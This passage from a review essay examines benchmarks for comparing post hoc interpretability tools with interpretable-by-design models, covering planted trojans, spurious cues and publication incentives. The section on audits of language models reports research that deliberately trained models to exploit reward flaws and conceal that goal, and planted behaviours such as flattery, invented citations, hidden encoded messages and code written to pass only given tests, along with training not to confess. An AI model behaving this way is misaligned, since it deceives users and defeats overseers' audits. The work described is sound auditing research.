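Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted bugs at three stages. They altered the training data, either by putting every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest or by mislabeling 10 percent of the images. They reset some of the trained model's weights. At test time, they used images unlike those in the training data. They then applied feature-attribution methods, such as the saliency maps described earlier, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

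The maps highlighted the misleading backgrounds. But when 54 people acted as quality testers, some still recommended selling the model that relied on those backgrounds. The testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

The main obstacle here is one part of the scoring. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with a mask showing where the background was, and a concept bottleneck doesn't produce a map of pixels. The testers' ratings could have covered both kinds of model. Fixed weights are a lesser obstacle, since anyone can train a bottleneck on images of birds against skies, and Koh and colleagues ran a very similar experiment.

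In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images of one class. They asked 200 people whether they would deploy the resulting models, and warned only some of them about possible misleading cues. None of the explanations helped the unwarned people. Among the warned, only TCAV helped, and only with visible cues. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user names. Julius Adebayo, the first author of both studies, later helped build Steerling-8B, so at least one researcher has experience with both debugging tests and interpretable-by-design models.

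Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, came closer to testing discovery. They planted 12 trojans in a standard image classifier. A trojan makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji, and others were styles applied to the whole image. The most realistic were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label the image as a cicada.

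The tools in the main test generate images that push the network towards the wrong answer, and these images may resemble the trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, they picked correctly 49 percent of the time, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

The same network also contained four secret trojans, which became part of a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of the five entries identified all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. This is good evidence that post hoc tools can find a defect their users don't know about. But a team that trained its own network would have had nothing to search for, because the trojans existed only in the organisers' network.

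### Audits of language models

Samuel Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, also led an auditing game in 2025. His team trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal that objective. Three of four auditing teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People who know the objective can't play such a game, so it is hard to use as a regular benchmark.

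Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, loyalty to Russia's interests and inventing citations, in Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model from Meta. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to confess, giving 56 models in all. The agent questions a model, with or without an extra tool, then makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour. Another language model checks whether any guess is right.

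With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which has a second model write many passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, although in one set of runs they raised the agent's detection of hostility to AI regulation from 1 time in 16 to 8. The best tool doesn't look inside the audited model, so a team with a by-design model could use it too. A fair comparison would need to measure what each approach adds to that tool.

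According to Orgad and colleagues, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) compares methods for locating circuits and causal variables, the latter being places where a network represents something that affects its answer. They welcome it because few interpretability papers compare their method with alternatives. But a method can locate a circuit accurately without helping anyone repair it.

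Other researchers test circuit-finding tools on networks whose circuits they already know. They can compile a short program into a transformer's weights, as Lindner and colleagues did with a tool called Tracr, or train a network to follow a chosen algorithm. This makes the right answer unusually certain, but an entrant who substitutes another architecture no longer has a known circuit to check against.

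Security researchers also use model-based tests. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition that ran from May to August 2025. Entrants had to reconstruct the triggers hidden in forecasting models and had no access to the poisoned training data.

| Benchmark | What entrants receive | Planted defect | Score | What keeps by-design models out |
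|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Networks trained by the researchers | Misleading backgrounds, wrong labels, reset weights, unfamiliar images | Similarity of pixel maps; people's ratings | The pixel-map score |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Networks with and without a cue | Tag, stripes or blur | Similarity of explanations; people's ratings | Explanation scores made for particular post hoc methods |
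| Casper and colleagues, 2023 and 2024 | One image classifier | 12 known trojans and 4 secret ones | Choosing or naming the trigger | Fixed weights |
| Auditing game, 2025 | One language model | Hidden objective | Naming the objective | Fixed weights |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 versions of one language model | 14 behaviours | One correct guess in ten | Fixed weights |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | Trained models | No defect to repair | Locating circuits and variables | Fixed weights and the choice of task |
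| Models with known circuits | Constructed networks | A complete algorithm | Recovering the circuit | Fixed weights |
| *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* | Poisoned forecasting models | Hidden triggers | Reconstructing the trigger | Fixed weights and no training data |

### Parts of a recipe that already exist

Some benchmarks do let researchers train their own models. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) uses one called Spurious-Motif. Each of its datasets contains 18,000 artificial graphs, made of nodes and links. A small pattern in each graph determines the right label, and the larger structure around it is a distraction. A number $b$ sets how strongly the distraction is associated with the label. It is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 in the training data and one third in the test data, where the distraction gives no clue to the label. Researchers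 can easily vary the defect by changing $b$, but they already know what the distraction is, so the benchmark can't test whether they would discover it.

The April 2026 paper *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* covers the repair stage. It compares methods, some of them from XAI, for correcting image models when data is scarce and the misleading cue is strong. Such a comparison could in principle include an interpretable-by-design model, provided that the score depends only on predictions.

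AuditBench could also become part of a recipe, because Sheshadri and colleagues released their training data and the pipeline that produced it. A team could fine-tune Steerling-8B on the same example conversations and then audit it. But the 14 behaviours are now public, so the organisers of a sealed test would have to generate new ones.

In 2026, Mack and colleagues ran a search for poisoned documents that came close to a recipe-based test. However, they knew what they had planted, started from an example of it, and had built one of the competing models.

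### When the same data plants unequal defects

If both teams train on the same poisoned data, their models may not learn the defect equally well. Koh and colleagues' bird experiment suggests this, since the misleading backgrounds caused more errors in the standard model than in the bottleneck models.

Casper and colleagues' trojans varied in strength even within one network. The researchers changed about 1 image in 3,000 for each patch trojan, and the patches fooled the network between 92 and 98 percent of the time. They relabelled twice as many images, about 1 in 1,500, for each object trojan, but the objects fooled the network only 31 to 43 percent of the time.

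To see how this could distort a comparison, suppose the organisers add phone numbers to 90 percent of the nurses' biographies in the training data and to none of the professors'. One team trains a dense model on this data and another trains a bottleneck model. Before any audit starts, the organisers take 1,000 new biographies of professors that each model classifies correctly, add a phone number to each, and count how many each model now classifies as "nurse". Suppose the count is 900 for the dense model and 300 for the bottleneck model.

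The share that changes is what Adebayo and colleagues call the spurious score:

$$S = P\bigl(f(x_{\text{cue}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr),$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction for the original input, $x_{\text{cue}}$ is the same input with the cue added and $j$ is the class that the cue suggests. Here $S$ is 0.90 for the dense model and 0.30 for the bottleneck.

Now suppose that an auditor has no interpretability tools at all. The auditor reads five professors' biographies that contain phone numbers and notices the defect if the model gets at least two of them wrong. Ignoring other errors, the probability of this is

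$$1 - (1-S)^5 - 5S(1-S)^4.$$

It is over 99.9 percent for the dense model and 47 percent for the bottleneck. If the organisers simply counted successful audits, post hoc interpretability would appear to have a large advantage even though nobody had used it.

The organisers can correct for this by training each model on several versions of the data and measuring $S$ each time:

| Nurses' biographies with a phone number | $S$, dense model | $S$, bottleneck model |
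|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.60 |

They would then give the dense team the model from the first row and the bottleneck team the model from the last row. Both models have a score of 0.60, and the auditor without tools would find the defect in either one 91 percent of the time. If one team still did better, unequal defect strength would not explain the difference. A real benchmark would also need a subtler defect, because tools can add little when the auditor already succeeds 91 percent of the time without them.

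Matching the defects in this way does hide one advantage of the bottleneck, its resistance to the cue when both models trained on the same data. The organisers should therefore separately publish how strongly each model learned the defect from identical data and how often each team found a defect of equal strength.

The organisers would need to take similar care in scoring repairs. If both teams remove two thirds of their defect in the 90 percent version, $S$ falls from 0.90 to 0.30 in the dense model and from 0.30 to 0.10 in the bottleneck. The dense team has made the larger absolute improvement, but the bottleneck is still the safer model. The organisers would have to decide before the audit whether to score the reduction in $S$ or its final value.

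Measuring behaviour first is common in some of this work. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues checked that their classifier could tell sky from bamboo 97 percent of the time in pictures without animals. In 2022, they called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1. Fixed thresholds like these would exclude the bottleneck with a score of 0.30 from the test.

Some cues are hard to add to an existing input. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, instead compares naturally occurring examples. For the gender cue in the biographies, it would take everyone who isn't a nurse and compare how often the model predicts "nurse" with and without "she" in the text. A statistical test then determines whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

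Equally strong defects can differ in how hard they are to find. Casper and colleagues' style trojans fooled the network 82 to 100 percent of the time, yet no tool reliably helped people identify them. In AuditBench, the agent's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. This gap is larger than the gap between using the best tool and using none, so organisers should also plant defects in the same way in both kinds of model.

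### What the concept library already names

The by-design team's list of concepts may also affect the result. If the list happens to include "contact details", the team may see the phone-number defect as soon as it looks at the concepts that favour "nurse". Having that concept is a bit like having the warning that Adebayo and colleagues gave some of their participants. If the list has no such concept, the cue may leak into another concept or end up in an unlabelled part of the model.

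Madsen and colleagues built an unusually broad library of labelled concepts for Steerling-8B. Their program extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into these concepts. They accept, though, that a fixed set can't capture everything, so the model also has unlabelled concepts. An auditor would have to work out what each of these means, much as a post hoc analyst does with sparse autoencoder features.

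Post hoc tools can depend on a list of concepts too. One of the two entries that found all four secret trojans in the 2024 competition used a language model to list words related to each of the network's classes, then looked for words that the poisoned network was more sensitive to than a clean one. This worked partly because the triggers were everyday objects, which a long list of common words is likely to include. Such a list would work much less well for a defect that has no familiar name, such as a particular combination of punctuation and sentence length.

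The organisers could ask for the library before choosing the defects, then plant some that it includes and some that it doesn't, and report the results for each group separately. They shouldn't use only defects missing from the library, because broad coverage is a benefit if most faults in practice have ordinary names. The fair proportion of each depends on what share of real faults such libraries cover, which researchers could estimate from faults developers have already found.

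### When the weaker model has fewer faults

A model needs certain abilities to show some defects. One behaviour in AuditBench is to respond to an impossible problem with code that passes only the given tests. Another is to hide encoded messages in text, but only when the model believes it is producing training data. A model that can barely program, or can't recognise such a situation, may not show the behaviour. An auditor would then find nothing, which a careless reader might take as a sign of safety. A weak model can also make so many ordinary mistakes that the planted one becomes hard to notice.

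The rule for matching capability therefore has to cover the skills the defects depend on, as well as average performance. The organisers should also check that the models still match after planting the defects, because the trojans that Casper and colleagues planted lowered their network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

Training two models to the same capability can give them defects of different strengths. Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer needed nearly seven times as much text to reach a similar loss to the dense model it was compared with. If benchmark organisers had spread poisoned examples evenly through the text, ParityTransformer would also have seen nearly seven times as many of them, and it might have learned a stronger defect simply because it needed more training. The organisers would have to adjust the number of poisoned examples for each model and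 measure the defect again.

### What counts as a finding

Even with well-matched models, the organisers need to decide when a team has really found the fault. Isabelle Lee and colleagues address this in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, published in May 2026. They argue that a targeted test must be able to prove a debugging claim wrong. Their three criteria, mentioned earlier, work as follows:

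- **A stable causal unit.** The feature or concept should have the same role in different contexts. They cite a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests that researchers identified on chat data and that failed to generalise to web text.
- **Predictable effects of intervention.** The same edit should reliably change the model's behaviour in the same way on similar inputs.
- **Clear criteria for success or failure.** The claim should specify in advance which results would refute it.

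They also warn that several explanations can fit the same evidence. For example, if a translation model's training data contains only male doctors, a neuron that makes it use masculine words could be responding to doctors or to men. Telling which requires a text about a female doctor or a man in another profession.

The paper rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction, and none meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and concept bottlenecks fail on prediction. The ratings come from reading the literature, not from giving every method the same test. The paper also overstates one piece of evidence for bottlenecks when it says experts edited the model's predictions in the x-ray study. Koh and colleagues only simulated those edits, and correcting the concepts for one patient doesn't change the model.

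Both teams could still meet the three criteria in a recipe-based benchmark by submitting the same kind of claim. The bottleneck team might predict that deleting the concept "contact details" will lower the spurious score from 0.60 to below 0.10 and reduce accuracy on unaltered biographies by less than one percentage point. The post hoc team could make the same prediction about setting a particular feature to zero. The organisers would test both edits on new biographies, including some in a different style, and compare the results with those from editing randomly chosen concepts or features.

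Such a rule would be much stricter than the one in AuditBench, where the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. The agent can therefore succeed with nine wrong guesses, but a developer who acted on all ten would make nine unnecessary changes to the model.

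## Why researchers rarely run a comparison they may lose

A team can build its own test without waiting for a shared benchmark, as Mack and colleagues did when they planted "deploy" and "confidential" in their training text. But a strong competing method might perform better, and a team that can publish its own method without the comparison has little reason to take that risk.

### When the risk is worth taking

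A simple decision model makes this more precise. Suppose a team has finished a new method, either interpretable-by-design or post hoc, and is deciding whether to test it against the best method of the other kind. The values here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them:

- Publishing without the comparison is worth 7.
- Publishing a comparison that the team wins is worth 10.
- Publishing a comparison that the team loses is worth 3.
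- Running the comparison costs 1, whoever wins.

If the team expects to win with probability $p$, it should run the comparison when

$$10p + 3(1-p) - 1 > 7,$$

which means when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. A team that thinks its chances are even expects 5.5 from running the comparison and 7 from skipping it. So it skips the comparison, even though other researchers would learn a lot from a contest whose result nobody can predict.

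When teams run only the comparisons they are likely to win, the published record can mislead readers. Suppose 100 by-design teams have chances of winning spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and each team knows its own chances. If they all ran the comparison, about 50 would win. Under the decision model, only 29 run it, and their average chance of winning is 86 percent. If 100 post hoc teams were in the same position, they would also win about 86 percent of the comparisons they published. Someone who read only the by-design papers would conclude that by-design methods usually win, and someone who read only the post hoc papers would conclude the opposite.

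This assumes that a team publishes its losses. A team could instead leave a lost comparison out of the paper and still get the 7, less the 1 it has already spent. It would then run the comparison whenever its chance of winning was above one third. About 67 of the 100 teams would do so, and readers would see the 44 wins but none of the 22 losses. Teams that can hide losses therefore run more comparisons, but the published record is more misleading.

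A team can also improve its chances by choosing a weak method to compare against. This can happen unintentionally, because people usually know their own method best and spend longest tuning it. In four of the six comparisons described earlier, the builders of the readable model chose the competing method, and all four produced a main result that the builders could present as good news. Outside researchers ran the other two, and the readable model did well in one and badly in the other. The decision model would predict this pattern, but six studies is a very small sample, and the builders' models may have been good.

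With $W$ for the value of winning, $L$ for losing, $V$ for publishing without the comparison and $c$ for the cost, the team needs a chance of winning above

$$p^* = \frac{V + c - L}{W - L}.$$

Changing one value at a time shows which incentives matter:

| Change | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 71% |
| Losing is worth 6 instead of 3 | 50% |
| Publishing without the comparison is worth 4 instead of 7 | 29% |
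| Winning is worth 8 instead of 10 | 100% |
| The comparison costs 3 instead of 1 | 100% |

In the last two rows, even a team that is certain to win only breaks even.

### What reviewers and conferences reward

Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers get too much credit for papers without practical tests and too little for papers with them. Reviewers can accept a paper because its method is new, without asking for an application, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". In most of machine learning, by contrast, researchers must show that a new method improves results on an established benchmark. In the decision model's terms, Orgad and colleagues claim that $V$ is too high and $W$ too low.

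Their evidence is mostly their own judgement of the field. They give one figure, from a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, where 21.8 percent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The share might be higher at an ordinary conference, since these papers were submitted to a workshop on that subject. But we can't tell from the figure whether the flagged papers were less likely to be accepted, which an author deciding what experiments to run would want to know.

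There is also some evidence that negative results earn little credit. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) collects cases of errors that researchers found but had trouble correcting. One team claimed that its new optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, was better than a widely used one. Another researcher discovered that the team had tuned the older optimizer badly, but he never wrote a paper about it and said publicly that the research community wouldn't value one. In another case, a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) received 2 percent as many citations as the original.

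Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes. The citation figure is also hard to interpret, because the critique appeared in a less prominent journal and few critiques are cited as often as the papers they criticize. Researchers who refute a rival's paper at least win the argument, but a team that reports its own method's defeat may have no method left to promote. The reward for publishing a losing comparison could therefore be lower than in these cases.

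Research on sparse autoencoders offers more direct evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (February 2025) listed only three studies in which the autoencoders had helped with a practical task, and said they knew of only two in which the autoencoders hadn't. The small number of studies fits the idea that researchers avoid such tests. The two failures fit less well with the prediction that nearly all published tests are wins, although five studies are too few to estimate the proportion reliably.

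NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, has since added a "Negative Results" label that authors could choose for main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting. Reviewers use the same form as for other papers but interpret the criteria differently. The conference set a high bar for significance and originality, and its two examples are very broad results. One proved that a risk score generally can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and the other undermined the standard explanation of why neural networks work on new data. A paper showing that one concept bottleneck lost to one sparse autoencoder would be much narrower. It might fit better in the track for evaluations and datasets, where NeurIPS placed its example of a paper with negative results about AI in healthcare.

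The conference also adopted the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, as an official track. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes this as the first time reproducibility research has had a dedicated home at a major machine learning conference. A year earlier, Schaeffer and colleagues had called the challenge a respected venue with too little visibility, so the change addresses part of their complaint. But under the rules NeurIPS announced in May, authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal TMLR with at most minor revisions. A reproducibility track also rewards people for checking published results. Somebody could use it to repeat Basu and colleagues' study of medical emergencies with better scoring, but it is less help to a team running a comparison nobody has tried before.

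Researchers who work on language models can also submit to the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP. Its 2026 call for papers includes work on metrics that prevent a fair comparison of methods, which would cover many of the problems with explained variance and concept accuracy. Such outlets make a loss easier to publish, but a workshop paper usually counts for less than one at the main conference. In the decision model, these outlets might raise $L$ from 3 to 4, and a team would still need a 67 percent chance of winning.

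NeurIPS had already accepted the refutations proposal for its 2025 position paper track, so the conference was willing to publish criticism of its own procedures. The new label may change what researchers do, depending on how many papers carrying it are accepted and whether any of them report that the authors' own method lost.

### Three losses that researchers published

Some researchers have published comparisons in which an interpretability method clearly lost. Three of these are a good test of the decision model because they concern sparse autoencoders, which had already attracted a great deal of effort.

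The largest test of steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford benchmark that compares ways of making a language model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The researchers tested two layers in each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features, so the autoencoder always had a feature that supposedly matched. Most of the rival methods learned from up to 144 synthetic examples per concept.

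Each steered model answered ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to score the model. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2, as in the steering test by Wang and colleagues.

They also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text containing the concept above a randomly chosen text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

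| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
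| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Asking the model for the concept worked far better than changing its activations. When Wu and colleagues chose autoencoder features with labelled examples instead of relying on the published labels, detection improved greatly but steering did not. Bad labels therefore explain much of the poor detection but can't fully explain the poor steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering, so a direction that is useful for detecting a concept may be poor for controlling it.

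In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark published a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features with the tags that people put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums. For example, a feature that is often active in posts tagged "baseball", and seldom in others, is labelled "baseball". They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Steering with them still scored below prompting, although the paper's full title claims that sparse autoencoders "can" outperform simple baselines.

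The result shows that some autoencoder features steer much better than the AxBench average. But Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original paper and didn't run LoRA on their new concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only the best matches, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts at random. This matters because a user who needs to control a particular concept can't switch to one the autoencoder handles well.

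Jørgensen and Hansen also write that Wu and colleagues used the same steering strength for every feature, and they present their own choice of a separate strength for each feature as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the best strength for each concept, so this part of the explanation for the earlier low scores seems to be wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection more thoroughly. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and trained probes to answer them from a language model's activations. Some probes used sparse autoencoder features, and the others used the activations directly, with one of five standard methods. The researchers expected the features to help most when the training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from it.

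For most of these tests, they asked whether the autoencoder would be a useful addition to an analyst's existing tools. They used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with the autoencoder probes available and once without, and compared the results on separate test data. This prevents researchers from trying dozens of autoencoders and reporting only the one that did well on the test. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but having the probes available slightly lowered average test performance. The autoencoders didn't consistently help in the harder conditions either. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99) did poorly on French translations (0.64).

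The study also shows how easily the choice of baseline can affect a result. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that combine information from every token in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the autoencoder probes won 19.6 percent of the time against baselines that read only the last token, up from 2.2 percent in the team's earlier tests. When the team let the baselines combine information from every token too, the figure fell to 8.7 percent. Researchers who wanted to present the autoencoders favourably could have left out this last test.

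The third loss came from Google DeepMind, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its mechanistic interpretability team trained probes to detect harmful requests to a version of Gemma 2. They used 4,046 examples for training and tested the probes on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They predicted that a probe using only a few autoencoder features would be less likely to learn misleading cues, and so would perform better on the new data.

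Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better on the new data, scoring above 0.999. Probes on about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training data but did noticeably worse on the new data, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of these results and similar ones elsewhere, including AxBench, and planned to work on other subjects, such as models trained to be deceptive. The researchers suspected that the field had invested too much in autoencoders, though they did not dismiss them entirely.

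The test was seriously limited because the linear probe was almost perfect, so no method could have clearly beaten it. The probe had also benefited from the autoencoders. While inspecting their features, the researchers noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and they corrected the data before the final test. Without that correction, the probe might have learned to treat question marks as a sign of safety. Finding a misleading cue like this resembles the debugging task in the biography example, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by applying an ordinary probe to a large collection of text.

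### Why these teams could afford to lose

These papers show that researchers do sometimes publish losses, but their situations differed from the one in the decision model. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues' own method lost to prompting but easily beat the sparse autoencoders, so the paper contained a win as well. It also introduced a benchmark that others could use whichever method ranked first.

Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team had more at stake. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies and had helped develop the autoencoders being tested. This makes their willingness to publish more impressive, but it also makes the two studies weaker evidence about the rest of the field. Both groups had expected the autoencoders to have an advantage, so the decision model can explain why they ran the tests, but it is less able to explain why they published the results.

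One reason may be that the DeepMind team wanted the answer for its own planning. A group that might otherwise spend another year on a weak method benefits from learning early that it is weak. If that benefit adds 3 to the value of losing, a team needs a 50 percent chance of winning to justify the comparison, down from 71 percent. The form of publication fits the original model better, since Smith and colleagues released their results as a collection of informal notes and explained that they hadn't considered them a good fit for a paper.

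Losing also did relatively little harm, because all three studies compared tools on the same dense models. A researcher whose autoencoder loses to a linear probe can quickly switch to the probe. A team that has built an interpretable-by-design language model can't switch so easily, because the model is its main product.

### The price of a second model

The experiments themselves also required little money or computing time. Google had already trained the Gemma models and released sparse autoencoders for them. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each synthetic example, so 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts would cost under five dollars. For most forums, Jørgensen and Hansen could run their entire experiment within a day on a single machine with Nvidia H100 chips.

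A contest between the two approaches usually requires another training run. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.35 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running a finished model takes about two. Steerling's training therefore took roughly

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.35\times10^{12}) \approx 6.5\times10^{22}$$

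operations. In the main experiment by Kantamneni and colleagues, each of the 113 datasets had at most 1,024 training examples and an average of 1,945 test examples, with no more than 1,024 tokens in each. Running a model with 9 billion parameters over all of this text would take at most about $6\times10^{18}$ operations, some ten thousand times fewer.

In the decision model, a much smaller increase in cost is enough to matter. If the cost rises from 1 to 2, a team needs an 86 percent chance of winning for the comparison to be worth running, and at 3 the team gains nothing even if it is certain to win.

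The work of obtaining a comparison model falls mainly on post hoc researchers. A by-design team has to train its own model anyway, and can often download a dense model to compare it with. Even if the team trains the dense model specially, that may take relatively little training. For example, Mack and colleagues' larger dense model needed only a fraction of the text that their ParityTransformer did. A post hoc team has to find a suitable by-design model or train one. If this difference matters, we would expect by-design teams to run most of the comparisons, and they ran four of the six described earlier. In none of the six did a team test its own post hoc tool against a readable model.

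There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Use a released model.** Basu and colleagues tested Steerling-8B without training any language model themselves. But they had to accept the models that existed, which differed greatly in ability.
- **Train smaller pairs.** Pairs like the smallest ones in Guide Labs' scaling study would be affordable for many more groups, though their faults might differ from those of larger models.
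- **Adapt an existing model.** Fine-tuning a trained language model into a more readable form, as Draye and colleagues did, avoids most of the training cost, but it would test only designs that a team can add to a finished model.
- **Use classifiers.** Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models for birds and x-rays were tiny compared with Steerling-8B, and a classifier for short biographies could be small too.

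Classifiers used to have a different expense because people had to label the concepts. A language model can now do much of the labelling. Even at ten times what Wu and colleagues paid per synthetic example, labelling 400,000 biographies would cost about $240, although a person would still need to check the quality of the labels. The price of training therefore can't explain why researchers haven't run the comparison on small classifiers. Low rewards and the lack of a suitable benchmark are more plausible explanations.

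Commercial interests could make a company more or less willing to run the comparison. Guide Labs is promoting Steerling-8B, so if it lost publicly, it could lose customers as well as credit for a paper. If that lowers the value of losing from 3 to −4, the company needs an 86 percent chance of winning to justify the comparison. But a win would also be worth more to a company than to an academic team, and raising its value to 20 lowers the required chance to 50 percent. A company that sells post hoc tools faces the same choice. Either company may find it easier than an academic team to keep a loss private, because companies don't depend on publishing their results. These conclusions are inferred from incentives, not drawn from a documented case.

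Large AI developers also have an interest in the outcome, since most of their models are dense and post hoc methods let them keep using those models. Smith and colleagues at Google did publish an unfavorable result about a tool they had helped develop, but the tool that did better was also post hoc and worked on the same dense model. A result favoring an interpretable-by-design model would have been less convenient for Google, because acting on it could have required training a new model.

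## Whether the two approaches compete for the same job

Weak rewards and unsuitable benchmarks would matter less if the two approaches didn't compete. Some researchers think only post hoc methods apply to the models people use. Others think the two approaches help each other, answer different questions, or need years of development before they could be compared fairly. Each of these views is partly right, but they fit some decisions much better than others.

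### Most models in use are dense

The language models people rely on today are already trained, and most are dense. A hospital that discovers gaps in its chatbot's advice usually can't retrain the model with a concept module. Anyone who wants to reduce the harm such models do this year has to work with the existing weights, and would learn little from testing post hoc methods against an interpretable-by-design model that nobody uses.

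Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from by-design researchers. Gao and colleagues write that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical mechanistic work, concludes that interpretable-by-design models typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that they saw "no signs" of by-design techniques becoming cheap enough for the most capable models.

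But developers keep training new models, and they can still change the architecture before each training run. If concepts reduce capability by a small fixed amount, as Madsen and colleagues claim, then that penalty doesn't become a stronger argument against them as models grow. They also estimate that the concept module would make up less than 1 percent of a frontier model's parameters. Their results came after the DeepMind post, so "no signs" now seems too strong. Still, their largest model has only 8 billion parameters, and the module makes only the last step of the computation readable. Weight-sparse training tries to make the whole network readable and has a far larger penalty, so the penalty for interpretability depends on how much of the model somebody needs to read.

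Some people, such as regulators who inspect a finished model, can't choose between the two approaches. They have to use post hoc methods or test the model's behaviour from outside. By contrast, a court that wants to predict re-arrest may lose nothing by using Rudin's three rules.

### Tools that combine the approaches

Another argument against a contest is that researchers can use each approach to improve the other. Gao and colleagues, for example, proposed "bridges" that would let an analyst use a weight-sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the sparse model alongside a finished dense model, and before each attention and feed-forward block they add a pair of translators:

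$$\hat s = \mathrm{AbsTopK}(E h), \qquad \hat h = D s.$$

Here $h$ and $s$ are the dense and sparse models' activations at that point. $E$ and $D$ are learned matrices, and AbsTopK keeps only the entries with the largest absolute values. Training pushes $\hat s$ towards $s$ and $\hat h$ towards $h$. The researchers also run hybrids, in which one model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model runs the remaining layers. They adjust the sparse model's weights until the hybrids make nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

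In principle, an analyst could find a node in the sparse model that responds to "she", switch it off, and translate the change back into a dense classifier of biographies, but Gao and colleagues describe their results with bridges as preliminary. Rudin's objection still partly applies, because the sparse model is separate and might reach the same answers by different steps. The hybrids make this less likely, since the two models have to be interchangeable at many intermediate points as well as at the output.

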